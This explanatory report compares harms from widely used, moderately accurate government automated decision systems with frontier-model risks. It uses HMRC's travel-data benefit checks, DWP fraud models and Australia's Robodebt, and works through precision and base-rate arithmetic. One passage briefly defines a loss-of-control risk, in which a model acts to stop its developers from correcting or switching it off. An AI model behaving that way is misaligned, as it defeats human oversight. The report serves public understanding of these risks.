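# The risks of many moderately reliable AI systems in state administration, compared with frontier-model risks

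## What these systems are and what they are compared with

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which tax returns to review, and whether a traveller's face matches a passport. An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes an official decision, using fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. Such systems predate the current interest in AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, gives the traditional example of a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula.

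In this report, a mediocre system is an automated system accurate enough for an agency to adopt and wrong often enough to harm many people. Most of these systems work tolerably well. Because the definition depends on scale as well as accuracy, a program that gets 99 cases in 100 right can still qualify if it handles a whole country's claims. Much of the public argument about AI risk concerns the most capable general-purpose models and the disasters they might cause. The report compares the two dangers by asking how each harm arises, who notices it, and whether anyone is accountable for it, meaning that an identifiable person or body has to explain the decision, face judgment on it and put it right.

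### Four kinds of system

The simplest kind applies fixed rules to records, often through data matching, which compares records from two databases and treats a difference as a sign of error or fraud. For example, in August 2025 HMRC, Britain's tax authority, began a national rollout of checks comparing Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), and a parent who leaves the country for more than eight weeks normally loses it. A departure with no matching return suggested that the family had emigrated.

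Some of the recorded departures had never happened. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and people who booked business trips but changed their plans without cancelling the outward journey. Other families lived in Northern Ireland and had come home through an airport in the Republic. A 2024 pilot included an early check of payroll data, which can show that a parent still earns a British wage. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that HMRC removed that check from the early stages when it rolled out the scheme.

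A learned risk score is a number estimating how likely a person or case is to involve fraud, crime or need. Developers give a program past cases with known outcomes, and the program finds which combinations of characteristics went with which outcome, so nobody writes the scoring rule by hand. Amsterdam tested one such model, Smart Check, on welfare applications between April and July 2023, but no longer uses it. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description in clumsy machine translation, explains that the model used 15 data points, including facts about housing, assets and income, to label each application as worth investigating or not. One enforcement officer then checked the label, a second investigated, and an official from another department made the decision. A check by an official before an automated finding takes effect is called human review.

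Biometric matching compares a measurement of someone's body, usually the face, with a stored one. At an electronic passport gate, for example, the software turns the camera image and the passport photograph into two lists of numbers, calculates how similar they are, and opens the gate if the similarity passes a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and raising it stops more impostors but also more honest travellers.

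Language-model assistants answer questions, summarise files and draft letters. One entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a municipality that is testing Microsoft Copilot in its office programs to learn whether it helps employees work more efficiently. Such an assistant can cause harm without deciding anything. A caseworker may rely on a faulty summary, or a citizen may miss a deadline because of a wrong answer, and the loss can be as large as if a rule had wrongly rejected the claim.

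### The objection that the famous failures were not AI

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by spreading a year's income evenly over fortnights, is probably the best-known failure in this field, and its method was simple arithmetic. When a royal commission, a high-level public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023, Anton van den Hengel, who directed an Adelaide research centre, objected to treating Robodebt as a warning about AI. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023), he called the scheme "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale".

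Robodebt was not AI. The commission described a rigid "system of business rules" that could take only predefined actions, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* also acknowledges that the scheme was not AI, but still treats it as a cautionary tale about automation.

The distinction between simple and learned systems makes almost no difference to the person who opens the debt notice. The harm came from the state's authority behind the figure and the number of people who received one, and neither depends on the technique. A learned model might have estimated fortnightly earnings more accurately, but its figures would still have been guesses, so it is not clear that more AI would have solved the problem. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues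 that the scheme built in an official assumption that welfare recipients were potential cheats, and that simple systems can do this as readily as learned ones.

The technique does matter for diagnosis. An official can read a fixed rule, and an error in it affects everyone in the same circumstances, which gives investigators a pattern to find. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) says that administrators can trace a surprising database result step by step, but may be unable to explain or reproduce an AI system's reasoning when it suggests denying someone a benefit. The technique also limits what a case can prove. Robodebt is good evidence of how institutions act on a computer-generated finding, but it is no evidence of how neural networks go wrong, and people who cite it in arguments about AI should acknowledge that limit.

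The label also has practical consequences, because an agency can avoid a duty by choosing what to call its system if the rules for AI and basic automation differ. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argues that the same rules should cover both. The European Union's AI Act applies only to AI systems, and MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found that organisations often mislabel these systems as mere algorithms.

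### Why agencies adopt them, and why a state's errors weigh more

There is a serious case for automation, partly because delay does harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier writes in *AI in Government* that 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, and suggests that software could shorten the queue by doing a preliminary review of the documents. He sees a similar use in the immigration courts, where millions of cases are waiting. Cost is another motive. The White House Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* tells US agencies to seek the best value for taxpayers and better public services.

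HMRC estimated fraud and error in Child Benefit at £270 million for 2024–25, or 2.0% of spending. It expected the travel-data checks to return £14 for every £1 spent. The NAO noted that British ministries usually expect such work to return at least £3 for every £1.

These systems should also be compared with officials, who are inconsistent. According to Amsterdam's own analysis, Smart Check treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age and nationality, and was better than a caseworker at picking out applications worth investigating. The city wanted its pilot to work, but the comparison is still the right one because officials also make mistakes, which few agencies count.

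Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported in October that US agencies were turning to AI as their workforces shrank. An IT official at the Agriculture Department told her that the cuts had made it untenable to keep a person checking the output. Staff shortages can therefore push an agency towards automation while removing the people who would have caught its errors.

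Companies automate for similar reasons, but their mistakes can lose them customers. A shop whose fraud filter rejects a good customer may lose the sale to a competitor, which gives it a reason to fix the filter. A family wrongly refused Child Benefit cannot apply to another government, so the agency lacks that incentive, and in the short run the refusal even saves it money. Unlike a shop, the state can also stop someone's income, seize their wages to recover a debt, or imprison them.

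In return, people are legally entitled to notice of what the state intends and a chance to answer. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer a hearing before they end welfare payments. Automation makes these rights harder to uphold because it lets the state make accusations with little effort, while hearings still take a lot of work. According to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, HMRC suspended payments immediately in the first phase of the British scheme, without telling the families first.

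### Frontier models and the six dimensions of a risk profile

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. People fear three sorts of harm from such models. The first is misuse, in which somebody uses a model to design a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The second is loss of control, in which a model pursues aims its developers never intended and acts to prevent them from correcting it or switching it off. The third is a large accident, in which a model with authority over something important, such as a power grid, fails badly without anyone intending harm. Some laws now define the worst of these outcomes as catastrophic risks, with thresholds for deaths or financial damage.

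Mediocre systems and frontier models overlap, so the comparison is between two patterns of harm rather than two sets of machines. A frontier model that summarises benefit files and gets a few per cent of them wrong is a mediocre system in that job. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, as saying that more than three quarters of the largest US agencies had given a major chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini to at least 10,000 employees.

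A risk profile describes such a pattern along six dimensions, and the British travel-data scheme can illustrate all of them. Frequency is how often the harm occurs. NAO's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of those claims as eligible, which is about 14,000 families. Severity is how bad each instance is. In this scheme, the harm was losing a modest regular payment until HMRC restored it, which is painful for a poor household but far less serious than death or prison.

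Correlation is the tendency of errors to occur together because they have a common cause. For example, the same gap in the travel data led to the errors affecting all the Northern Irish families. Visibility is how easily victims and overseers can tell that something went wrong. People can see from their bank accounts that a payment has stopped, but an applicant may never learn that a risk score moved them down a queue.

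Reversibility is how fully anyone can undo the harm. HMRC could restore the money, but not the time claimants spent on the more than 22,500 calls it had handled by February 2026. The last dimension is who bears the harm. Parents bore the harm from the scheme's mistakes, while the savings went to the Treasury. The NAO put the gross savings at £60 million, against an initial assumption of £128 million for the year.

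The harms people fear from frontier models are nearly the opposite. They are rare or so far unseen, extreme, perhaps permanent, and likely to fall on people who never dealt with the system.

### How many systems there are

The fullest official count of government AI use cases comes from the United States. The 2025 federal inventory, which OMB published on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 total. Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the change was mainly in what the agency reported. The rise in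 generative AI is harder to attribute to reporting changes. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

Many of the uses in the inventory are for office work or science. Some reach the public directly, including 17 at the Social Security Administration that support services and benefit claims, and 170 at the Department of Justice that support law enforcement. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, including a call-centre voicebot at the Department of Veterans Affairs. They must test high-impact systems and manage their risks.

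A use counts as high-impact only if AI output is "the principal basis" for a decision, whereas the previous administration's test also covered AI that significantly influenced one. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis when it informs a human who then decides. Agencies examined 110 uses presumed to be high-impact under the rules and concluded that they were not. Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risk.

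The count leaves out other systems. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. It also lets agencies pool everyday commercial uses, such as drafting documents or sorting email, in a single list. It does not cover state and local governments, and a purely arithmetical scheme like Robodebt would most likely not count as AI.

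The Dutch register covers more kinds of system because it accepts rule-based tools. Its 1,424 entries in April 2026 included a decision tree that helps inspectors choose which new healthcare providers to look at, and a model of bicycle traffic. The register had 675 entries at the start of 2025 and 1,000 that September, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In that letter, the responsible minister told the lower house of parliament that it was not yet the right time for a legal duty to register. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens complains in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that, without such a duty, the public can see only a selection of algorithms and incidents often stay hidden.

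Estimates of the gap depend on what is counted. In October 2024 the Dutch audit office found that the central government was using or had tested 433 AI systems and had registered 5% of them (DutchNews, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). Two months later Open State (2024), a transparency campaign group, estimated that the register held 2% of all government algorithms with a significant impact on people, which would put the total in the tens of thousands. The tax office had identified 84 such algorithms and published 35 when the finance ministry reported to the Tweede Kamer, and the separate agency that pays income-related benefits did not plan to finish registering its own until 2026.

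Even a complete register would be a poor measure of harm. One entry may describe a tool that a dozen clerks use, and another a check on every benefit claim in the country. OMB's list of reporting fields covers the vendor, the training data and the appeal process, but has no field for how many people a system affects or how often it is wrong.

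## How a small error rate produces many wrong decisions

Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud check on 1,000,000 recipients, 1% of whom are committing fraud. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present. The check catches 80% of the fraudsters, which is its detection rate, but it also flags 5% of the honest recipients. Each honest person it flags is a false positive, and the 5% is the false positive rate. Most of the people flagged are innocent, although a manager who hears these figures may well assume that most are guilty.

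Of the 10,000 fraudsters, the check flags 8,000 and misses 2,000. Of the 990,000 honest recipients, it flags 49,500. The agency now has a list of 57,500 names, of which 8,000 belong there, or about 14%. This figure is the check's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Roughly six out of every seven people on the list have done nothing wrong. In general:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

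The result is so poor because honest recipients outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate flags more honest people than the check catches fraudsters. If the base rate were 10%, the same check would have a precision of 64%. A tool that did well on a batch of suspicious files, where fraud is more common, can therefore do badly on the whole caseload without any change to the software.

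If the false positive rate falls tenfold to 0.5% and nothing else changes, the check's precision rises to about 62%. That is very good by the standards of this field, but the check still flags 4,950 honest people, who then have to explain themselves.

HMRC's 2024 pilot of the travel-data check on Child Benefit produced real figures close to these. The NAO reports that HMRC drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants, opened 3,656 enquiries and judged 61% of those claims ineligible. That makes about 2,200 ineligible claims, or 1.1% of the sample, and about 1,400 wrong flags, or 0.7% of the remaining claimants. The 61% may be slightly too high, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not answer its letter, and some of them may have been entitled to the benefit. The detection rate is unknown, because nobody checked the claimants whom the data did not flag.

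### Accuracy and thresholds

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is a nearly useless measure when fraud is rare. The check with the 5% false positive rate correctly flags 8,000 fraudsters and correctly clears 940,500 honest people, so it is 95% accurate. A program that never flagged anyone would catch no fraud but would be 99% accurate, because 99% of the people are honest.

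Many systems produce a risk score, and the agency flags cases that score above a threshold it chooses. The table uses invented but plausible figures for one scoring model applied to the same million recipients at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Fraudsters caught | Fraudsters missed | Honest people flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody flagged | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | – | 99% |
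| High | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50% | 99% |
| Middle | 8,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 14% | 95% |
| Low | 9,500 | 500 | 198,000 | 5% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 3,000 more fraudsters and flags 44,550 more honest people, about 15 for each extra fraudster. Lowering it again flags 99 more honest people for each extra fraudster caught. The ratio worsens because the most obvious cases have the highest scores, so each lower threshold adds weaker cases. Moving the threshold can reduce either missed fraud or false accusations, but the agency needs better data or a better model to reduce both.

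The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly flagging someone does nine times as much harm as missing a fraudster, the agency should flag a case only when the chance of fraud is above 90%, but if missing a fraudster does nine times as much harm, it should flag any case above 10%. Statistical analysis can't determine that ratio, so an official has to choose it, or it will be set by default. HMRC's internal auditors found that staff had changed the travel-data check before its national rollout without properly considering how much risk the organisation was willing to accept.

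Precision can also drop after a pilot ends. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's welfare ministry, used an algorithm to select Housing Benefit claims for review. In the pilot, two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported from official figures that, over three years of real use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate and more than 200,000 people were needlessly investigated. One possible reason is a falling base rate, since the first round of reviews corrects mistakes that have built up over years and leaves fewer to find. Another is that a bigger programme also reviews claims ranked as lower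 risk.

### A wrong flag and a wrong decision

A wrong flag selects an innocent person for a check, and it leads to a wrong decision if the agency then takes something away from that person. How often this happens depends on what the agency does between the flag and the decision, so the same software can be nearly harmless in one office and damaging in another.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a milder arrangement for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants who cannot wait for their first regular one. DWP made 1.4 million of these payments in 2024–25. A machine-learning model scores the requests and sends the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, the employee does not see the score. The employee also receives some randomly chosen requests and is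 not told which they are, so a flag should not prejudice the decision. When the employee approves a flagged request, the median delay is one day.

DWP counts a model's flag as correct if the employee declined the payment, so an employee who wrongly refuses an honest claimant improves the model's recorded performance.

In the first rollout of the travel-data check, HMRC immediately suspended payments to flagged families. HMRC told the NAO that this was not automated decision-making because staff suspended the payments themselves. That is true, but staff acted before families had a chance to respond, so a wrong flag became a wrong decision on the same day. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. Most wrongly flagged families now have to complete some paperwork but keep their payments.

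### Total harm and the number of checks

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

total harm = people checked × chance of a wrong finding × share never corrected × harm per wrong finding

Suppose an agency checks 100,000 people and reaches a wrong finding about 4% of them, or 4,000 people. It then buys better software, which halves the error rate to 2% and lets it check 300,000 people, so it now reaches wrong findings about 6,000. If the other factors affecting harm stay the same, total harm rises by half (3 × ½ = 1.5), even though the agency can truthfully report that it halved its error rate.

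The formula is rough. It counts a corrected mistake as harmless, although people suffer harm before the correction. In the British case, HMRC had completed 93% of the enquiries into eligible families by the end of December 2025, which left about 1,000 families still waiting. A fuller formula would include that harm and allow for errors that arrive together and overwhelm the people who correct them.

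Automation tends to increase the number of checks an agency makes because it makes more of them worthwhile. Suppose each confirmed case saves the agency £1,000. If a check costs £200 of an official's time, the agency breaks even when one check in five finds something. If software cuts the cost to £10, the agency breaks even at one in a hundred, so it can keep checking people even when 99 out of 100 are innocent. Its accounts don't include the hours those people spend finding documents.

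HMRC forecast a 14-to-1 return on the scheme, against the usual minimum of 3 to 1. If savings are proportional to the number of ineligible claims found, precision could have dropped from 61% to about 13% before the scheme failed that test. A return-on-investment test therefore protects public money but gives very little protection to people flagged by mistake.

HMRC opened between 200 and 400 enquiries a week when the rollout began in August 2025, and up to 5,200 a week by October. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. The payroll check takes judgement, so HMRC moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office had searched five years of travel records instead of the pilot's 12 months, and HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had started. The wider search is partly why the enquiries included families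 whose child was born after the supposed absence.

The rollout had about 6.5 times as many enquiries as the pilot but about ten times as many wrong ones (roughly 14,000 against 1,400), so the error rate rose along with the volume. Some of the increase may have come about because HMRC, when settling cases, began to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and a few ineligible claimants were probably accepted as eligible.

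### How much error there is already

Defenders of automation can rightly reply that ordinary administration also makes many mistakes. The Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of its benefit spending, in the year to March 2026, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) attributes £6.8 billion of this to suspected fraud, £2.0 billion to honest mistakes by claimants and £1.1 billion to mistakes by officials. It was the 38th year in which the auditor declined to give the department's accounts a clean opinion because of fraud and error.

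Officials' mistakes also left claimants £1.2 billion short. By comparison, if all 14,000 families whose payments were wrongly suspended had gone ten weeks without the current £27.05 a week for a first child, they would have missed less than £4 million in total. HMRC paid the families back. People who judge automation by its scandals can easily overlook the £1.2 billion, because few of the claimants who lost it made the news.

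Better data matching could prevent some of these losses. DWP overpaid £62 million because it failed to account for income from other benefits, although the auditor points out that the department's own records show which benefits a claimant receives. A further £3.7 billion went unclaimed because claimants made mistakes that lowered their own payments. Data matching can help an agency find these underpaid claimants as well as overpaid ones.

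The Government Accountability Office's *Improper Payments* reports that US agencies estimated $186 billion in improper payments for the 2025 fiscal year. The improper payment rate was 6.1% in Medicaid (the health programme for people on low incomes), 14.9% in unemployment insurance and 32.7% in the Earned Income Tax Credit for low-paid workers.

US law calls a payment improper if an agency should not have made it or paid the wrong amount, including too little, so an improper payment is not necessarily fraudulent. Overpayments made up $153 billion of the total and underpayments $10 billion. Another $14 billion lacked the documents needed to tell whether the payments were right, and $8 billion went to people who were entitled to it but was paid in a way that broke a rule.

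The most quoted figure of this kind is the 36% improper payment rate for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, an emergency programme for self-employed and gig workers that paid out $121.2 billion between April 2020 and September 2021. In *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, Weidinger (2026) calls the rate "staggering", uses it to argue for more data sharing between agencies, and thinks it understates what taxpayers lost. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of Labor Did Not Meet the Requirements for Compliance* (2024) breaks the rate down. Reviewers found 18.53% of payments improper and could not classify another 17.40%, nearly half of the total, because the paperwork was missing or inadequate. Some of those unclassified payments may have gone to criminals, and others to people who had lost income but could not document it, such as self-employed hairdressers.

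The Government Accountability Office's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion from all the unemployment programmes during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department replied that the model behind the estimate "likely overestimates the level of fraud", but did not dispute that fraud was rampant at the outset.

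These statistics support the case for automation less directly than they seem to. Computers already do much of the work in all these programmes, so the figures combine errors by software, staff and claimants, and do not show how often officials would err alone. They also leave out almost all wrongful refusals. Reviewers estimated the 36% from a sample of weeks for which a state had paid benefits, so workers whom the state had wrongly refused could not appear in it. An agency could therefore lower its improper-payment rate by turning away more people who qualify.

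### A fair comparison

A fair test compares an automated system with the process it replaces and counts both payments made to people who aren't entitled to them and payments withheld from people who are. It should also count the trouble each process causes everyone else.

The advances model performs fairly well. DWP says it finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection, but that is a weak standard. If 1% of requests were fraudulent, only 3% of such a tool's flags would be correct, and if 20% were, 60% would be. The old process is a better comparison. The Department for Work and Pensions' transparency record *Universal Credit Advances Model* notes that, before the department had the model and its other data checks, it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. A day's delay for some honest claimants is a much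 smaller burden than an appointment for all of them. However, the averages hide differences by age. The model flagged some age groups more often than 35-to-44-year-olds, although its flags for those groups were correct less often. DWP plans to retrain it.

Amsterdam's own analysis had rated its Smart Check model above a caseworker, but in the live pilot the model did not outperform caseworkers and showed bias again, as Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review reported in 2025. The city dropped the project in 2023. HMRC's pilot did better. Its precision was 61%, compared with 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks and roughly 40% in its earlier tax credit checks. This result shows that a new source of data, with experienced staff to screen the matches, can find more ineligible claims while bothering fewer innocent people per claim found. It does not show that software beats an official's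 judgement, because the other checks often used data too and looked for different problems.

The advantage disappeared when the staffing changed. On the NAO's like-for-like measure, which includes the cases that payroll checks removed, the share of matches confirmed as ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. A pilot tests a whole process, including its staff, so its results stop applying when the agency changes the process or the staff.

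Before the rollout, HMRC compared the scheme with asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time, and expected to wrongly affect less than 1% of recipients. That forecast was correct, since 14,000 families are about 0.2% of 6.9 million. But HMRC had also assumed each of these families would face only a "small additional administrational burden". In practice, it stopped their payments and sent many of them a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

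## One wrong rule applied to everyone: Australia's welfare debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits and make them repay the excess. It could create a false debt even when every record was correct, whereas many of the mistakes in Britain's travel-data scheme began with a bad record, such as a flight that a family booked but never took.

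Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients report their income every two weeks to Centrelink, the benefits office of what was then the Department of Human Services. Employers report wages to the tax office, often as one total for the year. Robodebt used the yearly totals to check the fortnightly reports. A Federal Court judge who heard a class action over the scheme, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, described the procedure, which went roughly like this:

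1. The department obtained a person's income for a past year from the tax office.
2. The system spread that income evenly over the period of employment, which is called income averaging. If the employer had given the whole year as the period, the system divided by 26.
3. It compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the averaged income was higher and implied an overpayment, the system sent a letter telling the person to confirm or correct the figures by a deadline.
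5. If the person did not explain the difference in time, the system treated the averages as real earnings, recalculated the benefit and sent a debt notice.
6. If the person did not pay, the department could take the money from a tax refund or a bank account. It also used private debt collectors.

### A false debt from true records

A simplified example, with an invented benefit rule, shows how this went wrong. A recipient gets A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

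A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and draws the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income for that time, so A$500 is the right amount.

Years later, the system divides her A$26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was out of work:

benefit at A$1,000 of income = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

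apparent overpayment = (500 − 50) × 13 = A$5,850

The department bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The 10% penalty it could add would bring the bill to A$6,435, almost all of the A$6,500 she received.

A man who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the same year, drew the same benefit for the same 13 fortnights and reported no income really would owe A$5,850. He and the woman would have the same yearly income, benefit payments and reports, so nobody could use the records the system compared to tell them apart.

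If the woman's employer had entered the exact dates of her job, the system would have averaged her pay over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year, so a false debt could depend on how a payroll office filled in a form. Students were especially exposed because the academic year does not coincide with the tax year, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

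### What automation changed

Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), they picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for more specific payment details. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, often because the recipient agreed that the average was about right.

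Robodebt kept the averaging but removed most of the checking. A discrepancy, which had previously been a reason for an official to investigate, was now enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Terry Carney, a law professor who spent nearly 40 years on welfare appeals tribunals, noted in 2018 that the law put the burden of proof on the state, as Pro Bono Australia reported. The acting Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had shifted "complex fact finding and data entry functions" to the individual, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017).

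Many recipients had little chance of doing this work. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to use the website. It wrote to former recipients at old addresses, or through online accounts they no longer checked. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials had good reason to expect that most debts would be calculated from averages.

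People who replied could also end up with debts based on averaging. Some logged on and confirmed that their yearly income total was right, but nobody warned them that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, about fifty times its previous rate of 20,000 file reviews a year. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes a press release from that November in which Alan Tudge, the human services minister, celebrated the increase. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone.

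It expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. That forecast largely ignored which cases were left. The old reviews had covered the most promising files, and the commission thought they had probably already found most of the money. The extra cases were weaker on average, as happens when an agency lowers the threshold on a risk score.

### How many people it affected

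The published totals differ mainly because they count different things.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1,149,190 | Reviews under three successive versions of the scheme |
| About 648,000 | Members of the class action |
| About 433,000 | People with debts based on averaging |
| About 381,000 | People who had repaid some or all of such a debt |

The number of reviews is the sum of three figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), and one person could face reviews for several years. The class action included about 202,000 people whose debts officials had worked out mainly from payslips, bank statements and other evidence the recipients sent in. Without them the class has about 446,000 members, close to Murphy's 433,000. Counts above 500,000 therefore probably include people who went through the process but whose final debts were not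 based on averaging.

The amounts of money are easier to reconcile. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The royal commission reported that the government wrote off A$1.751 billion, and Murphy put the debts at A$1.763 billion or more. These figures are within 2% of one another and almost certainly describe the same debts, which averaged about A$4,100 a person. The department had collected about A$751 million, an average of nearly A$2,000 from each person who paid.

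None of these totals measures how many people owed nothing. Some recipients had received too much, and the government cancelled their averaged debts along with everyone else's. Robodebt's false positive rate is therefore unknown. But the courts established that the department had no legal basis for any debt that rested only on an average.

Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Murphy read objections to the proposed settlement from people who felt ashamed that the state had branded them welfare cheats, and from a mother whose son killed himself after a demand for money that she says he did not owe. In a later judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) wrote that there were many documented deaths connected to the debts, and approved a second settlement that covers some bereaved relatives.

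### Why the warnings did not stop it

Lawyers identified the central problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with a law based on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, Human Services officials passed the concern to ministers and told them the scheme would need new legislation.

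By early March the warning was gone. Officials left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet and wrote that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. Nobody told Cabinet about the legal risk. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the submission. Asking parliament to change the law would have been awkward, because it meant changing the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them.

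Public warnings followed. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to Tudge to explain how averaging produced wrong debts, and journalists were finding examples every day. Tudge said on television that month that people with debts "may end up in prison". Ministers insisted that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed. A Social Services lawyer then advised that the department could use averages "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. The royal commission later concluded that pressure on the lawyer had influenced this advice.

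The Ombudsman's office began investigating in January 2017 and had the best early chance of stopping the scheme, but it depended on the departments for its evidence. Officials first gave it only the new legal opinion. When investigators pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and said Human Services had since changed the design to let people correct the tax data. In fact, the plan had always allowed this, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the investigators.

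In April the acting Ombudsman, Glenn, published the results in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). In a summary on the office's website, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017), he criticised the system's usability and transparency, and the department's planning and testing. He did not address whether averaging was legal. From then on, ministers cited his report as proof that it was lawful, so the investigation ended up protecting the scheme.

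The department accepted all eight of Glenn's recommendations. In April 2019, seven months before the scheme ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) praised "significant progress" in carrying them out. The office had raised the legal question again in 2018, but the department persuaded it to leave the matter out of the second report as well.

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed official decisions. By 30 May 2017, its members had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, according to Murphy. Human Services complied with the tribunal's order in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, so no court had to decide whether the method was lawful. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. Carney calculates in *Unraveling Robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2023) that only 0.05% of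 the unlawful debts reached the tribunal.

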